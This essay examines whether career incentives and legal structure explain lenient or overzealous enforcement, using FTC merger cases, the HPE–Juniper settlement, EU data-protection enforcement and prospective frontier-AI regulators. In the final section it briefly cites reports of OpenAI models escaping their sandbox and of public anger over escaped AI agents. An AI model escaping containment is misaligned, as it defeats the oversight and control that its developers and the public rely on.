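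The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Accomplishments* (2025) lists 67 merger actions between June 2021 and January 2025. Most never reached a court. Of the 20 lawsuits, four began before Khan arrived. The other 16 ended as follows, including two that courts finished deciding after she left.

| Result | Number | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies dropped the deal before a ruling | 7 | Nvidia–Arm, Lockheed Martin–Aerojet, Sanofi–Maze and four hospital deals |
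| Court blocked the deal | 4 | Kroger–Albertsons, Tapestry–Capri, IQVIA–Propel, Novant–Community Health Systems |
| FTC settled | 2 | Amgen–Horizon, Intercontinental Exchange–Black Knight |
| Court refused to block the deal | 3 | Meta–Within, Microsoft–Activision, Tempur Sealy–Mattress Firm |

The FTC won four of the seven cases that ended in court rulings, or eleven of fourteen if abandoned deals also count as wins. Khan preferred the second count. *'Losing Two Is OK,' FTC's Khan Says* (Koenig, 2023) reported her argument that abandoned deals outnumbered defeats. *Taking Stock of Merger Enforcement Under the Biden Administration* (Moss, 2024) likewise treated a high rate of abandoned deals as a success.

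The think tank ITIF (2025) was more critical, noting that 30 of the 66 actions in an FTC summary were deals that companies had abandoned without any legal challenge, and that the first Trump administration had filed two of the lawsuits. The FTC also credited itself generously in other cases. It listed Amazon's abandoned purchase of iRobot, which the European Commission had also been preparing to oppose. It described an appeal court as affirming its order against Illumina's purchase of Grail, but the court vacated the order and sent the case back, though it accepted most of the agency's evidence.

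An abandoned deal shows that the companies took the threat seriously, but not that the deal was illegal. Merger agreements usually have deadlines, so a long investigation can end a lawful deal as easily as an unlawful one. The number of abandoned deals could therefore reflect successful deterrence or wrongful enforcement. Outsiders can't check which, because the FTC kept many of the companies' names confidential.

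Khan's critics suspected that she was looking for headlines, and the pattern of cases gives them some support. Both merger suits that the FTC classed as "technology" failed. In the first, the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app, arguing that Meta would otherwise have built a rival app. The judge accepted that such a theory could succeed but found too little evidence that Meta would have built one. In the second, the FTC feared that Microsoft would keep Activision's *Call of Duty* games off rival consoles, but Microsoft had promised to keep supplying the games.

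On the other hand, half of the 16 lawsuits concerned health care, and the FTC lost none of those. A chair who cared only about publicity would not have spent so much effort on hospitals in Rhode Island and Utah. The FTC also won its widely publicized case against the proposed merger of Kroger and Albertsons, two of America's largest supermarket companies. The Biden administration did not challenge an unusually large share of mergers overall. According to Covington's *Biden Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution* (2025), the FTC and the Justice Department acted against at most 1.55% of reported deals in any of the administration's four years, with a record low of 0.91% in 2021.

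Khan's defence was close to the argument for the ten bold cases. Slashdot's *Lina Khan Is Taking on the World's Biggest Tech Companies*, which reposts a Wall Street Journal article, quotes her as saying she was "certainly not someone who thinks success is marked by a 100% court record", and that never bringing hard cases does severe harm. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who simply counts defeats, but an official whose cases were bad could say the same, so it can't show that hers were good.

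The more serious accusation is that she didn't mind losing. An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, cites her remark that when current law might not reach a violation, "there's a huge benefit to still trying". It also quotes an email, obtained by Congress, in which an FTC manager wrote, "I'm not sure being successful (or doing things well) is a ...". If a chair expects a defeat to persuade Congress to change the law, losing harms her less than it harms the company she sued. But the email records one manager's suspicion about her motives, and using test cases to try to change the law is an old and respectable practice.

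Timing is better evidence of overreach than defeats are. Under Khan, the FTC filed seven contested cases over business conduct other than mergers, three of them in December 2024 and January 2025, when she knew she would soon be leaving. Two of these, against PepsiCo and the drinks distributor Southern Glazer's, revived the Robinson-Patman Act. According to City Journal, the FTC had not used that law for more than 25 years, and economists have long criticised it for protecting competitors instead of competition. Khan said in a speech at the Brookings Institution that she had reviewed every statute Congress had given the agency to enforce, including some unused for decades.

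An official who files a case in her last weeks gets the publicity and leaves the result to her successor, like the attorney general in the earlier example who expects to become governor. The new leadership dropped the PepsiCo case in May 2025, but it initially continued the cases against Southern Glazer's and the tractor maker Deere. It would have had little reason to continue them if they had only been publicity stunts. The cases may also have been filed late because agencies often hurry to finish long investigations before a change of government.

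Khan didn't start the FTC's case against Meta, though people sometimes blame her for the defeat. The FTC sued the company, then called Facebook, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, under a chair appointed by President Trump. A judge dismissed the first complaint shortly after Khan took over, and her staff rewrote it with more evidence. The case went to trial under her successor, Andrew Ferguson. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that it no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

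Three chairs with very different politics pursued that case, so Khan's ambition can't explain it. The defeat also doesn't prove that the purchases were lawful when Meta made them. The FTC had to show that Meta still held a monopoly, and the market had changed a great deal while the case moved through the courts. McDermott's *5 lessons learned from US litigation wins/losses in 2025* lists the Meta case among four FTC defeats that year, along with Tempur Sealy, the Microsoft appeal and a challenge to GTCR's purchase of Surmodics. The FTC filed the GTCR challenge after Khan had left.

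Crane (2025), who reviewed the Biden administration's antitrust record in the *Virginia Law Review*, thinks any verdict must remain provisional for several decades. That seems right for Khan's effect on the law. On the narrower question of overreach, the evidence suggests that she accepted more legal risk than her predecessors and that some of the riskiest cases also brought the most attention. It doesn't show that she generally brought cases without regard to the evidence. Her career doesn't settle the question either, because suing technology companies had made her famous, but she had also argued for it since law school.

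It is also hard to know how much of the FTC's record to attribute to Khan. City Journal argues that the successful cases rested on conventional theories that the career staff would have pursued under almost any chair. If so, she deserves less credit for the hospital cases and more of the blame for Meta–Within. But the staff was changing too. Legal Newsline's *As court losses mount, Khan remakes FTC with like-minded hires* cites a Bloomberg report that 71 staff attorneys left between 2021 and mid-2023, with senior attorneys leaving at a pace not seen in at least two decades. Losing experienced lawyers makes difficult cases harder to try. Those who left may have disliked the new policy or Khan's management, or they may have been drawn by law firms, which pay antitrust lawyers especially well when enforcement is aggressive.

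### Leniency from above

The Revolving Door Project's *The Revolving Door in Federal Antitrust Enforcement* draws on public records requests to trace where departing antitrust staff went. Of those who left, more than half of the Justice Department's merger lawyers and the FTC's competition lawyers joined large law firms that mainly represent corporations. Almost half of the economists went to economic consulting firms or to companies that make many acquisitions, including Amazon, Facebook and Apple.

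Like Platt's figures for the SEC, these figures cover the jobs people took, not the decisions they made. Weaver's interviews suggest that law firms, at least in the 1970s, wanted the lawyers for their courtroom experience. The economists are more worrying, because some of them went directly to companies that the agencies investigate, and an economist can weaken a case by advising against it long before it reaches a judge. The evidence that career hopes encourage antitrust staff to go to trial is dated but fairly direct, while the evidence that they encourage leniency mostly shows only where staff went to work afterward.

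In the clearest recent allegation of leniency, the company seems to have had no need to offer the staff anything. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, behind Cisco. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop the deal, with authorisation from an acting head of its Antitrust Division. Gail Slater, President Trump's choice to run the division, was confirmed in March, according to Wachtell Lipton (2025).

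In late June, less than two weeks before the trial, the department settled. HPE could keep Juniper if it sold a line of wireless equipment for small businesses and licensed some of Juniper's software to competitors. News reports said HPE had hired lobbyists with close ties to the administration, and that senior officials in the department had overruled the division. In July the department dismissed two of Slater's deputies, Roger Alford and William Rinner, reportedly for insubordination. Both had objected to the settlement. Alford then accused well-connected lobbyists of corrupting the process. Defenders said the settlement served national security because a larger HPE could compete better with the Chinese company Huawei. Slater left in February 2026.

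American law requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest before it becomes final. A group of state attorneys general asked the court to reject this one, and Law360's *DOJ's HPE Merger Settlement Approved Over State Objections* mentions their concerns about political influence. Judge Casey Pitts had earlier suggested that the required sales were so minor that they might have been meant to "create the appearance" of a real remedy, but he approved the settlement in August 2026. In the ruling, quoted in Cooney (2026), *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*, he praised the states for bringing to light "the machinations at the DOJ that led to the settlement" but found that they had not shown it to be against the public interest.

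In his ruling, Pitts did not find that the settlement was corrupt, and courts give the government considerable latitude when reviewing one. But he did not accept that the process had been normal. Ghosh, in *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons*, sees the case as a sign that this kind of judicial review still has some force. The review did bring out information that the public would not otherwise have had, though even if Pitts had rejected the settlement, he could not have forced the department to take HPE to trial.

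Two former FTC officials, Baer and Balto (1999), argued that there was little credible evidence that politics drove antitrust enforcement. HPE–Juniper makes that view harder to accept. The staff lawyers had filed the case and prepared it for trial, so their hopes of a job at a law firm poorly explain the settlement. The reported pressure came through political access to their superiors, and everyone left in the division learned that they could lose their jobs for objecting. MLex later quoted Slater as saying that personalities and the administration explain many of the differences between enforcement agencies, although she thought institutional capacity also mattered a lot.

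The record therefore gives reasonable grounds to suspect agency heads of both overreach and undue restraint. A chair committed to a cause may file some cases she is likely to lose, and a department that wants to please political allies may give up a case its own lawyers wanted to try. The FTC used to have some protection from such political pressure, but a recent Supreme Court decision left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A company that dislikes what the FTC's lawyers are doing may now be able to appeal to the White House too.

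## Careers or legal structure? Evidence from data protection

Under European privacy law, a foreign company can effectively choose its main regulator by deciding where to put its European headquarters, whereas an American company can't choose its antitrust regulator.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce it. If a company's use of personal data affects people in several countries, the authority in the company's European home country normally leads the case, an arrangement known as the "one-stop shop".

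1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit and vote.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision, which has to follow the Board's ruling.

The exceptions are narrow. As the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) summarised them in a case about ChatGPT, another authority may act if the matter concerns only its own country, if people need urgent temporary protection, or if the lead authority declines the case.

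Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok have their EU headquarters in Ireland, as heise online's *Ireland* notes, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the largest cases. Critics have accused it for years of being soft on these companies. They tend to blame its officials' closeness to the industry, while its defenders blame the workload and the law. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company that moves its headquarters to Dublin gives the DPC a large new caseload, brings Ireland jobs and tax revenue, and becomes a possible employer for the DPC's staff.

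### The case against the Irish regulator

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still undecided. The DPC objected to this count because the regulator settles many complaints without a formal decision. By its own figures, it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority.

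However, the DPC did take more than four and a half years to decide the complaints about Facebook and Instagram that the privacy group noyb filed on the day the GDPR took effect. But fines are rare across Europe, where only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in one between 2018 and 2023, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the third of the DPC's three commissioners. Sweeney had worked for Meta from 2015 to 2021, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then running public policy for WhatsApp in Europe. noyb said that Europe now had "a US big tech lobbyist policing US big tech". The ICCL complained to the European Commission, arguing that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality", according to The Record's *Former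 Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*. One of Sweeney's interviewers had worked as a lawyer for technology companies, and a rival candidate had made an official complaint about this, the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reports.

The European Commission answered that it had no power over such appointments. Ireland's Department of Justice was "fully satisfied" with the process. A former colleague argued in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset* that someone who knew Meta from the inside could be very useful to its regulator. This argument applies the skill view to people entering an agency.

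Sweeney's appointment may matter for future cases, but she started in October 2025, so it can't explain the record that the critics were complaining about. The careers of earlier officials don't point clearly in either direction. Helen Dixon, who ran the DPC from 2014 to early 2024, left for another public body, Ireland's communications regulator. Gary Davis, the deputy commissioner who led an audit of Facebook in 2011, later took a senior privacy job at Apple. Nobody seems to have matched DPC officials' decisions to their next employers, as deHaan and colleagues did for the SEC.

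### Billions in fines, mostly unpaid

The DPC's best defence is the size of its fines. According to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*, it imposed €4.04 billion in fines between May 2018 and the end of 2025, including eight of the ten largest under the GDPR. That total is almost four times that of second-placed France, and roughly 57% of the €7.1 billion or so announced by all European authorities. The DPC's budget grew from less than €2 million in 2013 to more than €26 million a decade later. It has 295 staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

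But a regulator that oversees the largest companies will naturally impose the largest fines, and the annual totals depend on very few cases. In 2025 the DPC finished four large inquiries and imposed €530.77 million in fines. TikTok's fine for sending Europeans' data to China accounted for €530 million of that, and a fine on an Irish government department for another €550,000, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. All other fines came to about €220,000. France imposed 84 fines in the same year, worth €486 million.

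Hardly any of the Irish money has arrived. noyb said in September 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of its fines, which would be about €24 million. This sounds like proof of a sham, but the main reason is that companies appeal and don't have to pay until the courts have finished. TikTok is challenging its €530 million fine, and Meta is still challenging one of €1.2 billion from May 2023. An official who wanted to help Meta would hardly start by imposing the largest GDPR fine in history. (The DPC didn't want to impose it, as it happens, but the reason for that lies in the Board's decisions.)

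The money also matters less to the question of motive than to that of deterrence. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines. That is hard to reconcile with noyb's figure, which implies about €4 billion uncollected in Ireland alone, so one of the two counts probably misses some cases. Many contested fines will survive, so the estimate's share of about 40% is a pessimistic guess at how much will eventually fail. But if 40% of penalties did fail, whether or not the company was guilty, the accurate enforcer's deterrent in the earlier example would shrink from €270 million to €162 million. The lab would then break the rule, because it would gain €200 million by doing so. At least 74% of the penalties would have to survive for compliance to pay.

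### When the Board overruled Ireland

The Board's decisions are the best evidence about the DPC because they show what the DPC proposed before anyone corrected it. In these cases, other authorities looked at the same company, the same law and largely the same evidence.

| Case | Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices (2021) | €30m–€50m | €225m |
| Facebook's legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €28m–€36m | €210m |
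| Meta's transfers of data to the United States (2023) | No fine | €1.2bn |

The increases add up to at least €1.5 billion, more than a third of all the fines the DPC had imposed by the end of 2025. The total that the DPC cites as evidence of its toughness therefore includes a large sum that it had argued against imposing.

The Board changed findings as well as the size of fines. In the Facebook case, the DPC had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for targeted advertising, but the Board rejected that argument. It also told the DPC to investigate more of what Meta did with sensitive data. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul that instruction and lost in January 2025.

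A shortage of investigators explains why a case takes four years, but not why the DPC would propose no fine after finishing an investigation. Its judgement differed in some way from that of its peers.

The DPC's lower proposed fines need not reflect officials' hopes of a job in industry. The DPC had proposed ordering Meta to suspend its data transfers to the United States, and thought that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Part of the WhatsApp dispute concerned how to count several infringements and whether to consider the turnover of the whole Meta group, on which competent lawyers could disagree. The prospect of litigation may also have made officials cautious about proposing more than they were sure they could defend, because the DPC has to defend each decision in the Irish courts against some of the best-paid lawyers in the country, whereas the authorities demanding a higher fine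 don't. And the Board sees only the drafts that someone has objected to, so its cases make the DPC look more lenient than a random sample would.

Other authorities did not object to the DPC's drafts in three later cases, in which it fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in 2024, and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Perhaps the DPC had learned that the Board would publicly correct a lenient draft. Leaver's model of regulators who fear criticism would predict this, because the Board made lenient mistakes visible too.

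But two new commissioners had replaced Dixon in February 2024, and the Board's earlier rulings had settled several legal questions, which would make agreement easier for any regulator. The Board has also had its power since the GDPR took effect in 2018, which is when the DPC first gained the power to impose large fines. Because the DPC could never fine technology companies without supervision, a clean before-and-after comparison isn't possible.

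### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is rarely considered timid. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened a case on its own initiative after reading press reports, and on 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so each national authority could act for its own residents. The company blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and began negotiating.

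Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts that within weeks OpenAI had introduced a fuller privacy notice, an opt-out and age checks, and the service returned. The DPC was then still finishing the Meta transfer case, which stemmed from a complaint Schrems made in 2013.

In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the bug to the Garante, had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about this use of their data and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out an information campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

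Between those two dates, on 15 February 2024, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante kept responsibility for the violations it considered finished before then. According to Garante Privacy's *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024), the Garante sent the file to Ireland for the DPC to investigate any that were continuing.

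On 18 March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision. She considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the Board had said that if a company sets up its main European office during an investigation, the case moves to that country unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante replied that the opinion applied only to continuing violations. The judge disagreed, because the Board had written that the problem "mainly" concerns such violations, which implies that it can also concern others. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the substance of a case just to determine which authority could bring it. Other authorities had already handed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

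Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. The court explained why the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case but never showed how the DPC could have gained it, since the DPC's power comes from the Irish office and much of the conduct was over before that office existed. For example, OpenAI had 72 hours from 20 March 2023 to report the data breach, so the deadline passed before it incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March. If Christakis and Monga are right, there may be no authority that can punish the failure to report the breach on time.

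Christakis and Monga worry about what other companies will learn from the ruling. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU office. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all the national cases by opening an EU office a month before the first fine. The ruling comes from a single judge at first instance, and as of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should settle the point.

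### Overreach, error or boldness?

Some facts support the Garante's critics. It acted against ChatGPT, the most famous AI product in the world, ten days after a widely reported story. It then continued alone after its counterparts had stepped back. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times what the company had earned in Italy during the period, which would put those earnings at around €750,000.

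But the case shows little sign of overreach. Nobody disputes that the bug happened or that the Garante had the power to act in 2023. Even the Rome judge accepted that the formal proceedings had begun lawfully in January 2024. The later mistake, if it was one, concerned a point of law that no court had decided. The judge had each side bear its own costs because the questions were new, and two specialists think the Garante was right. The Garante also sent part of its case to Dublin, which an authority looking only for headlines would probably not have done.

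The annulment also does not show that OpenAI had complied, because the court did not consider that question. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start. They applied different law, but their finding makes it less likely that the Garante invented the problem. Wrongful enforcement is therefore unproven, and a missed violation is at least as likely.

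The 2023 ban was bold and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful. It quickly got users some protection, but it also cut Italians off from a useful service for a month. The 2024 fine was at worst an ordinary legal error, but it came twenty months after the breach, led to no further changes that anyone has documented, and has ended up showing companies a way to escape penalties.

The Garante's reputation has since suffered for other reasons. Police searched its offices in January 2026, and Rome prosecutors are investigating its president, Pasquale Stanzione, and the three other board members over alleged excessive spending and possible corruption in its decisions (Reuters, *Italy’s privacy watchdog, scourge of US big tech, hit by corruption probe*, 2026). Stanzione told reporters he was "absolutely serene". One member, Guido Scorza, resigned. In June Italy's Court of Auditors was also looking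 into the board's expenses (Ottopagine, *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio*, 2026).

These allegations are unproven and have little bearing on the ChatGPT case. Particle News' *Rome Prosecutors Probe Italy’s Data‑Privacy Chiefs for Embezzlement, Corruption* connects the investigation with disputed rulings on Meta and the airline ITA, and doesn't mention OpenAI. The Rome court's ruling two months later was based solely on the division of powers between Italy and Ireland. The affair is more relevant to the idea that job security keeps officials honest. Members of the Garante's board serve a single seven-year term, so they never have to please anyone to be reappointed. If prosecutors prove their case, the affair will show that this security leaves other temptations in place. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026) argues that the scandal exposes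 a structural weakness in European data protection, not just individual wrongdoing.

### The same officials under different rules

If weak enforcement comes from the legal structure, the same officials should behave differently when the rules change. In Italy, for example, the Garante fined Meta €805 million in November 2026, eight months after losing the OpenAI case. It found that Facebook's Android app had been scanning the photos and videos on people's phones without their consent to suggest what to post (Xinhua, *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data*, 2026). Because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, the DPC would normally have handled the case under the GDPR. But the Garante used Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code, which implements an older EU directive on electronic communications that has no lead-regulator rule.

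France has been doing this for years. In September 2025 its regulator fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million under French rules on cookies, which come from the same directive. Together they made up about 98% of the French total for 2025. The regulator imposed these large fines because it had found a law that allowed it to. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* attributes the concentration of fines in Ireland and France to the technology companies headquartered there, but Google and Shein both run their European business from Dublin.

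The DPC couldn't have copied this, however keen its staff were. Under the directive, Irish law gave it no power to impose large fines, and it had to prosecute in the criminal courts to obtain even small penalties. So part of the contrast between bold Latin regulators and a timid Irish one is due to their different legal powers.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Senior officials at most European data protection authorities are lawyers or civil servants on fixed terms with modest salaries, but their caseloads differ greatly.

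- Portugal has no technology giants to supervise, so the hope of a job at one can't do much to soften its decisions. Its authority nevertheless opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, worth €47,000 in total. It blames a procedure that requires defendants to submit physical originals and duplicates of their documents, and has asked parliament to change the law.
- Luxembourg, like Ireland, is a small country that has attracted multinationals with low taxes, and it leads the cases against Amazon. In 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest GDPR fine ever. Press reports had put its first draft at about half that, so its peers may have pushed it too. A court confirmed in March 2026 that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine, because the regulator had not assessed whether the company had been negligent.

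Portugal shows that an authority can issue almost no fines even without a revolving door. Luxembourg is evidence against the idea that a small host country will always protect the companies based there. Neither example supports a strong conclusion, because Portugal's cases are mostly small and Luxembourg's example rests on one company, Amazon.

The structural view explains the delays, the uncollected fines and the collapse of the OpenAI and Amazon cases very well, but it explains the low fines in the DPC's draft decisions much less well. Those seem to reflect an Irish view of what regulation is for, which might come from sincere legal caution, fear of losing in court, cultural capture or a wish not to upset the country's largest taxpayers. The public record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A direct trade of leniency for jobs has the least support, because nobody has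 shown that the officials who wrote the lenient drafts tended to go to work for the companies that benefited.

### A new procedure for cross-border cases

The EU has since changed the legal structure. Regulation 2025/2518 came into force in January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025). It sets common rules on which complaints an authority must accept, strengthens the right of complainants and companies to be heard, and imposes deadlines. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complicated cases. Other authorities will get access to a shared electronic file, which should help them support objections to a weak draft with evidence. The law covers both complaints and cases that regulators open themselves, as Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* explains, but not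 cases that began before April 2027.

Critics of the proposal warned that it would create about ten types of procedure, and every new procedural right gives a company's lawyers another ground of appeal. A deadline can also encourage a regulator to investigate less.

The procedural changes in April 2027 should at least provide a better test than any available so far. If clumsy procedures have slowed Irish cases, those cases should speed up even though the DPC's staff and their career prospects stay roughly the same. If DPC officials have been reluctant to confront large companies, they will submit draft decisions on time, but other authorities will again object that the drafts are too lenient.

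## Does the evidence carry over to frontier AI?

Researchers can't yet repeat the SEC and prosecutor studies with AI enforcers, who have decided hardly any cases. For now, researchers can only ask whether frontier AI resembles the older fields in the ways that seemed to affect officials' behaviour.

### Employers, shares and secrets

In the earlier example, winning a case against Lab A raised an enforcer's expected salary if twenty law firms might also hire her, but lowered it if her only other options were two rival labs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions a safety index that covers nine leading AI companies. With the same invented numbers and nine possible employers, she could expect to earn about €93,000 a year more after winning the case than after dropping it. That gain depends on the labs competing to hire her. Some leading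 developers are Chinese, and few American or European officials would move to one. The rest may all refuse to hire an official who has set a strict precedent.

A regulator's profession matters too. A lawyer in the New York attorney general's new AI unit could join any of the firms that hire SEC lawyers and prosecutors, so the evidence on those groups, though contradictory, applies fairly directly to her. An engineer who tests models for the AI Office has fewer options. Universities, non-profit evaluators and other governments might hire her, but only the labs would pay her much more. She is more like the patent examiners, who were more likely to be hired by a firm if they had granted it more patents. She can also do a lab a favour most easily, by reporting that her tests found nothing.

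A federal prosecutor can roughly triple her pay by becoming a partner at a top law firm. Labs have offered their most sought-after researchers millions of dollars a year, much of it in shares. The older studies barely touched the problem that shares create. Someone who leaves a lab for a regulator may still own shares in it, and she would then gain from leniency even if no one offered her anything.

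Suppose an official owns €2 million of shares in a lab worth €500 billion. A €600 million fine is about 0.12% of the lab's value, so it would cost her around €2,400, which is unlikely to sway her. An order to withdraw a model might cut the share price by 10% and cost her €200,000. Her shares would therefore matter most in the decisions with the highest stakes. American federal law generally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so she would have to sell the shares or stand aside. An agency with few engineers would struggle if many had to stand aside.

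AI enforcers also start with less information. Companies usually announce their mergers, and listed companies publish accounts that investors can check, but most of what happens in an AI lab's internal tests is known only to the lab. Leaver's model suggests that such secrecy will push nervous officials towards leniency.

The fast pace of AI development might make career incentives stronger. A frontier model may be obsolete long before a case about it ends, much as the market changed during the FTC's case against Meta. An official's knowledge of current models also goes out of date quickly, so she has to leave soon if she wants an employer to pay her for it. Well-educated bank regulators left about two years earlier than their colleagues, and AI specialists may well leave even sooner.

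### From government to the labs

Many well-known people have already moved from governments to frontier labs.

| Person | Role in government | Role at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI |
| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser in the White House science office, 2025 | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, from July 2026 |
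| Paul Christiano | Joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024; still an adviser at its successor, CAISI | Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, since September 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term | Anthropic director, since February 2026 |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency, until September 2026 | Joined Anthropic in September 2026 |

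According to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026), Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) lists several of the other moves and reports that former British prime minister Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic.

None of the people in the table had the power to penalise a lab. The AI Safety Institute and CAISI tested models with the labs' agreement, and Ball worked on policy. These moves therefore can't show whether enforcers trade leniency for jobs. An official without enforcement powers can still do a lab a favour, such as writing a lenient test report or arguing against a new law, but nobody has shown that any of these people did.

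Christiano's case is the most unusual because he holds both positions at once. Financial News reported that he had left CAISI, but the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, says he is still a senior adviser there. He is a voting member of the foundation's board, sits on its Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. At CAISI he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it takes one of the government's best-known alignment researchers off CAISI's main task.

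This appointment is hard to read as a reward for being friendly to the industry. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that Christiano said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It also reports that his committee has the final say over OpenAI's model releases. On the skill view, a lab would hire people who understand the risks, even if they criticise it. But OpenAI was also facing public anger over escaped AI agents at the time, which is a good reason to want a respected critic on the board.

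Critics on the left see these hires as a way to buy influence. The Revolving Door Project keeps a list of former Biden officials who have moved to AI companies (Beaty 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). A companion article, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari 2026), argues that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. People who left office in January 2025 can't offer leniency from the Trump administration. But they may still know the Democrats who run state governments and will soon control Congress, and the study of SEC comment letters suggests that such contacts can be valuable even if the official did no favours while in office.

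### Capture by a cause

Critics on the right have the opposite worry, that a movement concerned about AI safety has captured the officials. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, founding director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, joined the White House in 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan joined under a law that lets agencies borrow outside experts, whose employers usually keep paying them.

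Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. By 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz said there were "reasonable concerns" that fellows recruited in this way were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government.

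This theory deserves as much weight as Kwak's account of bank regulators, because it relies on the same mechanism of shared backgrounds and friendships. An enforcer from the AI safety movement might bring weak cases against every lab because she thinks the technology is too dangerous, or she might be lenient with Anthropic because she trusts the people there. Critics often don't distinguish these two predictions, though they imply very different enforcement records.

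So far the evidence consists of funding and acquaintances. Many people with no connection to Anthropic supported the chip restrictions for military reasons, so the company's agreement with Buchanan doesn't show that it influenced him. Matheny and Buchanan were policy advisers, and neither was enforcing a law against a lab. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said Congress passed the law he was hired under to bring in technical academics, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

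Defenders of such appointments often say that almost no one outside the labs has the necessary expertise. A rule excluding everyone who had worked at a lab would, for example, have excluded Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later held an oversight role at Anthropic. He gave up that role to test both companies' models for the government, and now helps to oversee OpenAI.

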